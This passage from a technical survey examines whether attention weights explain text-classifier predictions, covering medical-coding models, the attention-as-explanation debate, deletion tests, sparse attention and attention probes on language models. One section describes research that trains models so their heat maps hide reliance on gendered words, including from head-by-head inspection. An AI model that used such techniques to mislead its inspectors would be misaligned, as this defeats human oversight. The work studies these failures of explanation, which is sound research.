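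They repeated the plausibility test with a classifier instead of the physician. It rated 65 of 99 snippets from the imitation as plausible, compared with 48 from DR-CAML's attention and 44 from CAML's. The classifier's probabilities were poorly calibrated, and the uncertainty ranges for the imitation and DR-CAML overlap considerably.

They tested faithfulness separately by comparing the imitation's outputs with DR-CAML's on new summaries. The correlation was 0.79, but the F1 for matching DR-CAML's yes-or-no decisions was only 41.6%, perhaps partly because the imitation's outputs are not proper probabilities. The more plausible explanations come from a model that tracks DR-CAML's outputs fairly well but often makes different decisions. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a prediction before using one to explain the other.

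### Later versions of label-wise attention

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) gives CAML's formulas alongside those of two successors, LAAT and PLM-ICD. LAAT (2020) replaces the convolution with a bidirectional LSTM and scores each position as uₗ · tanh(Whₙ). This is Lin and colleagues' scoring formula with one row of W₂ for each code, but each head contributes only to its own code's score. PLM-ICD (2022) keeps LAAT's attention layer and uses a transformer pretrained on biomedical text as the encoder. This improves the hidden states, but each one can contain information from much further away than the ten words CAML's convolution covers.

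Other versions use the hierarchy of codes, which places broad groups of diseases above specific ones. *Combining Language and Topic Models for Hierarchical Text Classification* (du Toit and Dunaiski, 2025) describes JointLAAT, which first predicts the higher level and adds the result to the document vectors for the lower one. HiLAT splits a long document into chunks and applies label-wise attention first to the words in each chunk and then to the chunks. Du Toit and Dunaiski used label-wise attention with a frozen BERT encoder to sort general documents into topic hierarchies. This setup consistently did worse than recent methods that continue to train the encoder.

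The heads in Mrini and colleagues' parser are less closely tied to labels. The English parser has 112 heads to match the number of phrase categories, but no head is assigned to a category, and every decision can use the output of every head. Some specialization still emerged. Head 31 was the top contributor for 61.1% of the phrases that the parser labelled as verb phrases, and head 35 for 44.9% of those it labelled as noun phrases. For phrases labelled as sentences or clauses, the top contributor was head 52 in 48.6% of cases and head 31 in 22.8%.

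The parser's heads can still help diagnose errors. The parser mislabelled the clause "Fed Ready to Inject Big Funds" as a noun phrase. Of the nine heads that contributed most, four focused on the noun "Funds" and only two on the verb "Inject". This pattern fits the mistake, though it doesn't prove that shifting the attention would have corrected it.

### Evidence that professional coders marked

A physician's ratings apply only to the snippets he saw, so every new model needs a new round of rating. In *MDACE*, Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023) created a reusable test by hiring professional coders to mark the words that support each code in MIMIC-III records. Two coders marked 3,934 passages in 302 hospital charts. Two others, who specialise in billing for doctors' services, marked 5,563 passages in 52 of those charts. The passages average about two words.

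The two teams had different instructions. The hospital team marked sufficient evidence, as coders do in practice, and could ignore later passages that were equally good. The billing team marked all the evidence it could find. If a summary mentions hypertension four times, the hospital team may have marked only one mention, and a model's highlight on another would count as wrong. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report a score that accepts the marked words wherever they appear in the document.

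The coders often chose different passages at first. On three trial charts, agreement was 0.53 within the hospital team and 0.24 within the billing team, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After each pair discussed its differences and a supervisor settled the rest, agreement rose above 0.95. Many of the initial differences arose because coders marked the same information in different places.

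The table shows F1 scores on discharge summaries from the hospital team's charts, averaged over three training runs. EffectiveCAN is a later convolutional model with label-wise attention.

| Model | Words in the marked place | Same words anywhere | Exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML | 21.4 | 28.5 | 7.1 |
| EffectiveCAN | 36.2 | 47.7 | 25.3 |
| EffectiveCAN, attention trained on marked evidence | 43.0 | 56.8 | 27.8 |

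One of CAML's three runs did much better than the other two, which gave its first score a standard deviation of 12 points. The same design, trained on the same data, can therefore produce quite plausible explanations or poor ones, depending on its random start.

For the model in the last row, Cheng and colleagues added a loss term that penalizes the difference between a code's attention weights and the words that coders marked for it. This barely changed the F1 of the predicted codes on the development data (58.1 instead of 58.3). The highlights came closer to the coders' choices, which makes them more plausible but doesn't show that the predictions now rest on better evidence.

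The model was much better at finding single words than phrases. In a sample of 50 cases, it marked 30 of 33 one-word passages exactly, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For example, it highlighted "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". A partial match may be good enough for a coder who only needs to find the right line.

### Attention, gradients and their product

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) pointed out that earlier work on medical coding had neither tested attention explanations for faithfulness nor compared them with other established methods. They did both on a slightly modified PLM-ICD, training each version ten times from different random starts and testing it on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE.

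Their main alternative to attention starts from the gradient, which describes how a code's output would respond to small changes in a word's input vector. They multiply the gradient by the vector, number by number, and take the length of the result. Because the calculation runs back through the whole encoder, it can trace information to the word it came from. Their new method, AttInGrad, multiplies this length by the attention weight:

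score of word n for code j = Aⱼₙ × ‖Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ‖

Aⱼₙ is the attention weight, Xₙ is the word's input vector, fⱼ is the output for code j, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. A word needs a high value on both measures to get a high score. All three methods give separate scores for each code, but the scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a code from evidence against it.

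The table shows plausibility, measured as F1 against the coders' marks, with the standard deviation over ten runs. It also shows how often a method highlighted nothing because every word scored below the threshold.

| Method | F1, ordinary model | No highlight | F1, attention trained on evidence | No highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1% | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 13.5% |
| Gradient times input | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5% | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 7.3% |
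| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0% | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 1.2% |

AttInGrad applied to the ordinary model was about as plausible as attention trained with the help of coders' marks. Edin and colleagues still used some human marks to set the threshold.

In the deletion tests of faithfulness, AttInGrad beat attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The gradient method did slightly better still on sufficiency, which measures how well a method's top words alone reproduce the prediction. But it was the least plausible of the three methods, meaning that it agreed least with the coders.

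Attention may have varied so much between runs because it often gave high weights to punctuation marks and other tokens without letters or digits. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test summaries but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Runs with more of them in the top five had lower plausibility and comprehensiveness. Setting these tokens' scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2, still below AttInGrad's.

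Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about the surrounding text at these positions and that the attention layer then collects it. The training loss doesn't depend on where the encoder stores information, so the positions can differ between training runs. If this is right, a high weight on a full stop correctly shows where the last layer got its information, but not which words that information came from.

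Training with marked evidence raised the F1 of attention by 5.6 points but that of the gradient method by only 0.4. If the model had learned to rely on more sensible words, both scores should have improved clearly. The training probably changed mainly where the attention layer collects its information.

### How the measure changes the result

Researchers can score the same highlights as good or poor depending on what they count as a match. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) applied AttInGrad to two models trained by Edin and colleagues, one with evidence training and one without. They asked whether the highlights would at least direct a coder to the right place. The model with evidence training highlighted at least one correct word in roughly 80% of the 586 test cases, although exact matches were much less common. The same kind of model looks much worse when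 judged by F1, with scores of about 43.

Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where the highlights didn't overlap with the marked evidence. They judged that about half of these highlights meant the same as the evidence (46% for one model and 53% for the other). Some of the marks were also flawed. For a history of smoking, for example, a coder had marked only the words "in the distant past".

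The scores also cover explanations that no user would see, because they include every code that the coders assigned, whether or not the model predicted it. The model with evidence training predicted only 374 of these 586 codes. Beckh and colleagues point out that in practice only predicted codes matter, including wrong ones, whose explanations have no marks to be compared with.

The models also highlighted words that coders wouldn't accept as evidence. For one code, the highlights included "shingles" and the antiviral drug "acyclovir", and for depressive disorder they included "anxiety" as well as "depression". Beckh and colleagues doubt that a drug should count as evidence, since doctors may prescribe it for several conditions. But if the model uses the drug's name, a faithful explanation has to include it, like the restaurant's name in the Bella Roma example.

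Li and colleagues built a richer test set from newer records. Medical professionals marked an average of 36 passages in each of 150 discharge summaries, compared with 14 per summary in MDACE. The passages are longer, averaging 5.4 words instead of 2.1, and include indirect evidence such as medication.

Li and colleagues tested faithfulness by keeping or deleting the words with the most attention and measuring how well the model still predicted the codes. When PLM-ICD was given only the top 200 words (11% to 16% of the text), its precision fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set, so these words carry much of the information it needs. Deleting the top words reduced LAAT's performance most and PLM-ICD's less, in some datasets even less than CAML's. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps PLM-ICD find relevant information in the remaining text. Summaries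 also often mention a condition several times, which would reduce the loss.

Plausibility was very low for all three models. With 200 selected words, the F1 for matching the marked words was 3.1% for CAML, 5.0% for LAAT and 4.3% for PLM-ICD. These scores are low largely because so many words were selected. The professionals marked about 13 words per code on average, so even a 200-word selection that included all 13 would have an F1 of only about 12%. The scores are therefore not comparable with Edin and colleagues' 36.6%, which used a threshold chosen to give the best F1 on separate data.

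The language model Gemini 2-Flash scored much higher, at 30.1%, when Li and colleagues gave it a summary and a code and asked for the supporting passages. These passages may be very useful to a coder, but they can't show why PLM-ICD predicted the code, because they come from a separate model that was given the code. Training PLM-ICD's attention to match Gemini's passages raised plausibility by about one point and barely changed the accuracy of its codes.

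### Why a head attends to "and"

Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, looked inside the hidden states that label-wise attention selects. In one of their examples, the head for postoperative wound infection attends to the word "and", which seems absurd as medical evidence. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Kissane and colleagues used to find features, on PLM-ICD's hidden states. It approximates each hidden state x by a sum:

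x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is the feature's strength. One feature, for example, is active only for words related to depression. The hidden state for "and" contained a feature for the failure of wounds to heal. The encoder had apparently stored information about the wound there, which would explain why the head selected that word.

To test this more widely, they removed one feature at a time from the hidden states and listed the ten codes whose probabilities fell most for each. They then took the stop words (such as "and" or "the") to which the heads had given high attention, and checked whether the code in question was on the list of any strongly active feature. The code was listed in 91% of cases, more than with any of the simpler methods they tried for splitting up the hidden state. Several features can be strongly active at once and each has ten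 codes on its list, so the comparison with the other methods is more informative than the 91% itself.

The researchers also tested faithfulness by removing the features of highlighted words. This sharply lowered the probability of the predicted code but changed the probabilities of other codes little. Deleting whole words affected the other codes more, which is expected if a hidden state holds information about several conditions.

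These features can be used to split a class score further. In a model with a linear output, position n contributes αₗₙ(βₗ · hₙ) to code l. If hₙ is approximately a sum of features, this contribution divides into one signed part for each feature, αₗₙfᵢ(βₗ · dᵢ), plus a remainder for what the autoencoder does not reconstruct. A display could then show that "and" supports the code for an infected wound because of a feature about wound healing. Wu and colleagues instead measured the features' effects by removing them, which also captures changes in the attention weights.

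### One pattern for all of a class's evidence

A label-wise head uses a single set of weights for everything relevant to its class. For diabetes, this may include the diagnosis, a drug and a blood test. Grouping these together does little harm in medical coding, because most codes stand for one condition that a person can name.

When the classes are star ratings, the head for one star should attend to both complaints in a review about cold pizza and a rude waiter, so its heat map would not separate the food from the service. Signed contributions would show that both complaints support the low rating, but the reader would still have to work out from the words which aspect each complaint is about.

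A classifier could have one head for each aspect and a linear output layer, as in the four-word example. Each contribution would then belong to both a head and a class. The formula guarantees the link to the class, but the link to the aspect holds only if the head passes the tests in the previous section.

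## Whether attention weights show what a prediction depended on

Even if a head attends to the service in every review and its output counts towards the right class, its weights may not show which words the prediction depended on. Researchers have argued about this since *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace trained classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM, one attention head and a linear output layer on seven two-class tasks, such as judging film reviews and finding diabetes in hospital records. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither was reliably true in their experiments.

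### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with the change in the output when they left the word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A tau of 0.37 means that the measures rank about 69% of the pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

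The table gives the average tau for texts in each of the two predicted classes. The last column is for an encoder that processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains no information about neighbouring words.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leaving words out, LSTM | Gradient, separate words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| SST film review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
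| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

A long text has many irrelevant words, and their more or less random order lowers tau even if two measures agree on the important ones. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but noted that gradient and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other much better than either did with attention. Random order among irrelevant words should have lowered that agreement too. Jain and Wallace also warned against treating either measure as the truth. The last column is the best clue to why attention agrees poorly with the other measures, since it agrees well with the gradient when the encoder doesn't mix words.

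### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the head emphasised "waste" in the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and shuffling the weights among the words typically changed this by only 0.006. A computer search also found weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same output. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either is misleading.

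In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace searched, for every test text, for attention weights as different as possible from the learned ones that changed the output by at most 0.01. The search often found very different weights in all the datasets. The main exception was records the model had classified as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the output, probably because a few words identify the disease almost unmistakably.

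Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They accepted the correlation results but objected that no model had produced the swapped weights that the search found. A trained model learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. The IMDB reviews in these data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single score, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same score.

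This objection is even stronger for a classifier with several heads. With 30 heads and 179 words, 5,340 weights can vary freely, and a change in one head can cancel out a change in another. We would therefore learn very little about such a model by finding different weights that give the same output.

### Whether the model needs its weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed tests that keep the model intact, again using an LSTM with one head. They first trained a version that gives every word the same attention weight. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. On SST and two news tasks, it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped the news tasks from further tests, arguing that attention can't explain predictions on a task where the model doesn't need it.

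This baseline shows whether the task requires attention, but a model may rely on its attention weights even if another model could do without them. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) trained similar models with learned weights, then made the weights equal after training. This lowered F1 on the baseball and hockey posts by 9.8 points, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's model, trained with equal weights from the start, scored only 0.8 points below their ordinary one. The rest of a network evidently adapts to the weights it is trained with, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had argued. To test one head among several, a researcher should therefore make that head's weights equal after training.

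Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the ordinary model from eight random starts. On SST, the attention weights were similar each time. For records without diabetes, they varied widely, so a search that finds different weights for those records is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

### A model trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions while using different weights. Its loss was

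distance between the predictions − λ × divergence between the weights

A higher λ pushes the adversary's weights further from the original's. On all four remaining tasks, they found adversaries with clearly different weights and about the same F1 as the original. On diabetes, F1 was still 0.775 at an average divergence of 0.41, but it fell to 0.690 when the divergence reached 0.65, close to the maximum possible divergence of 0.69. On SST, the weights could change almost completely with little loss in F1.

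Wiegreffe and Pinter then asked whether the adversary's weights were as useful as the original ones. They built a simpler classifier that processes each word separately and gave it fixed attention weights from another model. The table shows its F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
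| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights are not arbitrary. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights, except on the anemia dataset.

This is good evidence that ordinary attention finds words that help predict the label. It is weaker evidence that the LSTM used those words, because a word can be informative without affecting a particular model. The adversary doesn't settle the question either, because it is a different network with different hidden states and may reach the same predictions in another way. Each model's weights could accurately reflect what that model used. With several heads, giving the simple classifier each head's weights in turn would show which heads find useful words.

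### Removing items until the label changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly, not what information the hidden states carry about the words. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, without rerunning the encoder.

The experiments used four datasets with five or ten classes each: Yahoo questions, and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some of the models pooled all the words at once. Others pooled words into sentences and then sentences into a document, and for these models the experiments tested only the weights on sentences. Each attention layer had one head.

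Removing the item with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. But in the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the label in 84% to 90% of texts, even though these models usually had ten sentences or fewer to attend to. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items until the label changed, in four different orders:

- at random
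- by attention weight
- by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight
- by the attention weight times that gradient

A good ranking should need few removals. Attention usually did better than chance but often much worse than the gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention in over half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient order beat attention at least 1.6 times as often as it lost. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the attention weight often did slightly better still.

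The previous section's formula explains why. With a linear output, the gradient with respect to an attention weight depends on how strongly the item's hidden state supports the predicted class over the others. Multiplying this gradient by the weight gives roughly the item's contribution, whereas the weight alone ignores the output layer. Serrano and Smith caution that multiple heads may behave differently, but the same reasoning applies to multiple heads. Each head-word pair has its own gradient, so the test could rank these pairs instead of words.

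The results also depended heavily on the encoder. In flat models with recurrent encoders, the predicted label often didn't change until most of the words had been removed. It changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder, which combines only a few neighbouring words. It changed sooner still without an encoder, and in those models ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better.

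If several sentences of a question each show that it is about sports, the prediction will change only after many removals, even when the ranking is correct. Comparing rankings is therefore more informative than counting removals.

### Hiding a word that the model uses

None of these experiments used words that a model was known to need. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues did so in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019). They picked such words and trained classifiers to give them little attention, by adding this penalty to the loss:

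R = −λ log(1 − total weight on the chosen words)

R is about 0.69λ if the chosen words have half of the attention weight, and about 0.01λ if they have 1%. For models with several heads, Pruthi and colleagues averaged the penalty over the heads. In another version, they penalized only the head with the most weight on the chosen words, so that someone checking the heads one by one would find nothing suspicious.

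One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make the models more likely to use words such as "she" and "Mr". The table shows accuracy and, in brackets, the share of attention on these gendered words.

| Model | Gender words removed | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
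| No encoder, one head | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| LSTM, one head | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.7% (under 0.01%) |
| BERT, head with the highest share | 95.0% | 97.2% (99.7%) | 97.4% (under 0.001%) |

Even with the penalty, the models were more accurate than models that never saw the gender words, so they must still have used those words. The result for BERT, which has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, shows that someone can check every head and still miss this.

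In a second, clearer test, Pruthi and colleagues labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. BERT's accuracy was 72.8% when the pronouns were removed, and at least 99.8% when they were present but received almost no attention.

The trick does not always preserve accuracy. In a third task, the chosen words were an entire film review, followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia. BERT kept its accuracy of about 90%, but the LSTM's fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and that of the model without an encoder fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, which is no better than guessing.

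Three graduate students also looked at heat maps from LSTM models for the surgeon task, 50 for each kind of training. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary attention and none with the penalty. They rated the trustworthiness of the maps from models trained with the penalty at 2.67 out of 4, slightly below the 3.00 for ordinary maps. Maps from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored 1.00, because they usually put all the weight on one uninformative word.

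The experiment shows that a low attention weight can't prove that a model ignores a word. This matters most when a company offers heat maps as proof that its own model is fair. However, these models were trained to produce misleading attention weights. The ordinary LSTM put half of its attention on gender words, so its heat maps would have revealed the problem.

### Two reasons why weights mislead

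Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which their models kept using the hidden words. When the researchers set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, because its encoder had copied the information into the hidden states of other words. The model without an encoder fell to about 50%. It had no way to copy information, so it had made the pronouns' vectors longer. A vector with a weight of 0.01 adds as much to an average as a vector 50 times shorter with a weight of 0.5.

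Copying also explains why swapped weights can have so little effect. Like Sun and Lu, Tutek and Šnajder treat the score of a classifier with one head and a linear output as a weighted average of the scores that its hidden states would get alone. The result always lies between the lowest and highest of those scores. Suppose the hidden states for "food great service slow" have scores of 0, 2, 0 and −2. The text can get almost any score between −2 and 2, depending on the weights. But if the encoder has spread the complaint over the whole text and the scores are −1.1, −0.9, −1.2 and −1.3, the prediction is negative for any set of weights.

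Tutek and Šnajder found something close to this in real models. On news articles that their LSTM classified correctly, the average hidden state on its own gave the correct class a probability of 0.887. Shuffling the attention weights of such a model changes its predictions little because they hardly depend on where the head attends.

The same calculation works for several heads when the output is linear, because the total score is then a sum of such averages, one per head, each with its own range. If a head's range is narrow in a given review, its heat map explains little, even if the head adds a lot to the score. Computing the range takes only one dot product per word, so a display could grey out the heat maps of heads with narrow ranges.

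### Attention, gradients and LIME in one classifier

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out what different explanation methods measure in a classifier with K heads, one attention layer directly on the word vectors, and a linear output. The heads use the query of a special classification token, which is the same in every text, so each head works like a pooling head, except that it also has its own value matrix.

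To get one attention score per word, researchers usually take either the average or the maximum over the heads. Lopardo and colleagues compared these scores with the gradient for a word's input vector, which in simplified notation is

gradient for word t = (1/K) Σᵢ αᵢₜ [aᵢ + (wᵢ · (vᵢₜ − v̄ᵢ)) bᵢ]

For head i, αᵢₜ is the attention weight, wᵢ the output weights, vᵢₜ the word's value vector and v̄ᵢ the head's weighted average of all the value vectors. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ depend on the head but not on the word. The aᵢ term describes how changing the word changes what the head averages, and the bᵢ term describes how that change affects the attention weights.

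The attention weight multiplies both terms, so attention and gradients should tend to agree in this model. This is consistent with the high correlations Jain and Wallace found for encoders that process words separately. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the relation may not hold in deeper models.

They also derived what LIME, the post hoc method that fits a simple model to altered copies of a text, would report. In long texts without repeated words, a word's LIME score is approximately

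(3 / 2K) Σᵢ wᵢ · (αᵢvᵢ − αᵢ′vᵢ′)

The symbols with a dash refer to the placeholder that LIME substitutes for the word. LIME therefore measures how much more the word contributes than the placeholder would. If a word's value vector has no effect on the output, its attention weight doesn't matter. If the placeholder contributes as much as the word, LIME gives the word a score near zero, so the score depends on the choice of placeholder.

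The two-head example from the previous section shows how much this can differ from attention. (It is too short for the approximation to be accurate, so the last column gives the contributions to the positive class, which LIME would roughly follow if the placeholder contributed nothing.)

| Word | Average attention | Maximum attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | 0.225 | 0.40 | 0 |
| great | 0.275 | 0.50 | +1.15 |
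| service | 0.225 | 0.40 | 0 |
| slow | 0.275 | 0.50 | −1.60 |

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post hoc methods give more useful insights than attention weights. But their formulas also support the conclusion that LIME's advantage comes from including the output layer, since one can compute the contributions exactly in a classifier this simple. A built-in explanation can include that layer too.

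Their only test of a deeper model used a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer, trained on IMDB. They compared LIME's scores with the average attention in the first layer for one negative review. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. One review isn't enough to tell how well the two agree in general.

### Keeping hidden states close to their words

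If mixing is the main problem, one remedy could be to make each hidden state keep more information about its own word. Tutek and Šnajder tried this on LSTM classifiers with one attention head. Their "tying" method adds a penalty on the squared distance between each hidden state and the vector of its word. Another method hides some words during training and trains the encoder to predict them as a second task.

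They tested whether this made the predictions depend more on the attention weights. The table shows F1 averaged over five runs, with the change in F1 after they shuffled the trained model's attention weights in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary | Tying | Predicting hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
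| World or business news | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Both methods made the weights matter much more, and usually lowered performance by about one point. On the news task, tying also lowered the average probability from a single hidden state from 0.887 to 0.615, so fewer positions could produce the prediction alone. Simply attaching the word vector to the hidden state had little effect on most tasks, perhaps because the rest of the network does not have to use the attached part.

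Deeper encoders made the problem worse. With three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary model's F1 on IMDB by only 1.4 points, but the tied model's by 21.3. Tutek and Šnajder call these tests preliminary, but the results suggest that such a remedy is even more necessary for heads on top of a 12-layer transformer.

A large drop after shuffling the attention weights shows that the prediction depends on where the head attends. The highlighted words still may not be the source of the information, because a hidden state can resemble its own word and also carry some of its neighbours' meaning. Tutek and Šnajder also describe faithful attention as attention to words that a person would judge relevant, which is closer to plausibility. By that standard, a highlight on "Bella Roma" would count as a failure even if the prediction did depend on those words.

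Tying acts on the encoder, so it would work the same for any number of heads. But it may hurt aspect heads, because a head for service relies on the mixing that tying limits to link "slow" to what it describes.

### Scaling each word by a learned score

Chrysostomou and Aletras left the encoder alone and added information about the word itself at the pooling step:

c = Σₜ hₜ αₜ sₜ

The new factor sₜ is a score that depends only on the word, so "rude" has the same score in every text. In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in the vocabulary, multiplies the word's vector by that number and sums the entries of the result to get sₜ. The tests covered five encoders, including BERT, and five datasets. Each model had one attention head on top of the encoder, and adding sₜ left accuracy about the same.

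They then deleted words from the text in order of importance until the label changed. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they ran the encoder again after each deletion, so the test covers the words themselves. The table shows the average share of words they had to delete for each of the two standard ways of computing attention scores.

| Ranking | Additive, ordinary | Additive, scaled | Dot product, ordinary | Dot product, scaled |
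|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 44% | 39% | 60% | 52% |
| Weight times gradient | 32% | 17% | 41% | 21% |

Scaling roughly halved the number of deletions for the combined ranking but helped the plain weights only a little. In the long anemia records, the combined ranking needed about 44 deletions instead of 220. For plain weights, the word ranked first became a worse guide to the prediction. With additive attention, deleting it changed 7.3% of labels after scaling, compared with 8.4% before.

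This is probably because a word's influence in the formula now depends on sₜ as well as αₜ, and a heat map of αₜ leaves sₜ out. The gradient includes sₜ, so the heat map should show the weight times the gradient, or at least the product αₜsₜ.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that their best ranking beat three post hoc methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. But for this comparison they applied those methods to models without scaling. Scaling usually lowered the number of deletions for the post hoc methods too, so part of the gain may come from scaling making the classifiers' labels easier to change.

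If a classifier has several heads, they could all share one score per word, or each head could learn its own. Separate scores would suit aspects better, because "slow" could then count a lot in the service head and little in the food head.

### Sparse attention

A weight of exactly zero, discussed earlier as a way to separate heads, removes a word's hidden state from the head's output, but other hidden states may still carry information about that word. For this reason, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, questioned whether zero weights make attention a clearer explanation of a text classifier's predictions.

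Saha and colleagues describe experiments with LSTM and transformer models on IMDB, SST and a collection of newsgroup posts. For each hidden state, the researchers calculated how strongly every input word influenced it and how widely that influence was spread. If a hidden state depended on a single word, the spread would be zero. They found only a weak link between hidden states and the words at the same positions, whether or not attention was sparse. Sparse weights also agreed less well with other measures of importance than ordinary weights did.

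The result doesn't depend on how many heads do the pooling, because the mixing happens before the pooling. A review classifier with 30 sparse heads would have tidier heat maps, but its prediction could still depend on the word "waiter" even if the maps were blank there.

Recent work makes attention sparse inside the transformer. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains a finished language model with a penalty on attention links, while requiring it to predict text as well as before. The computation for a given task then concentrates in a few heads and links. This is a more promising use of sparsity, because removing a link closes one route by which information moves between words. The paper still warns against treating the remaining links as a complete explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists the need to fine-tune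 a trained model as a limitation of the method. The explanation therefore describes the fine-tuned model, not the original.

### Averaging over heads or choosing one

Combining the heat maps of several heads can also mislead. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a certain word and sometimes used it anyway. As the model chose its next word, its average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages did not distinguish failures from successes, but they were taken over all heads, which can hide a few heads that differ sharply, just as summing heat maps can.

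The opposite approach is to choose one of BERT's 144 heads, or one of the many ways to combine them. Mylonas and colleagues proposed in 2022 to choose among such options by a faithfulness score. This makes sense if one head's map reflects the prediction better than the average, but the winner's score will be too high. If each of 144 unrelated maps had a 1% chance of scoring well by luck, the chance that at least one would is about 76%. A fair test would choose the map with one measure, check it with another, and compare it with the best of an equal number of random maps. Scoring the options by deleting words also requires running the model many times, which loses one of the main advantages of a built-in explanation.

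Choosing a single map also leaves out part of the explanation when a classifier's heads cover different aspects. In the review with excellent pizza and a rude waiter, the chosen head would explain either the praise or the complaint, although the three-star rating depends on both. It would be better to keep all the heads and test each one on the part of the score it contributes.

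## Attention heads on top of large language models

Lin and colleagues trained their encoder and attention heads together. Many recent classifiers instead use hidden states from a pretrained large language model. The language model stays frozen, and training changes only a probe, a small classifier that takes those hidden states as input.

Probes are popular because a language model already computes hidden states when it processes a text, so a probe can classify the text with almost no extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar et al., 2025) uses probes to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, with about a millionth of the computation that a medium-sized language model would need for the same job. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) uses them to estimate whether a model's forecast is correct,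 and *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) uses them to decide when to pass a question to a larger model. All three papers include an attention probe, which pools the hidden states with attention weights.

### One query and one value vector per head

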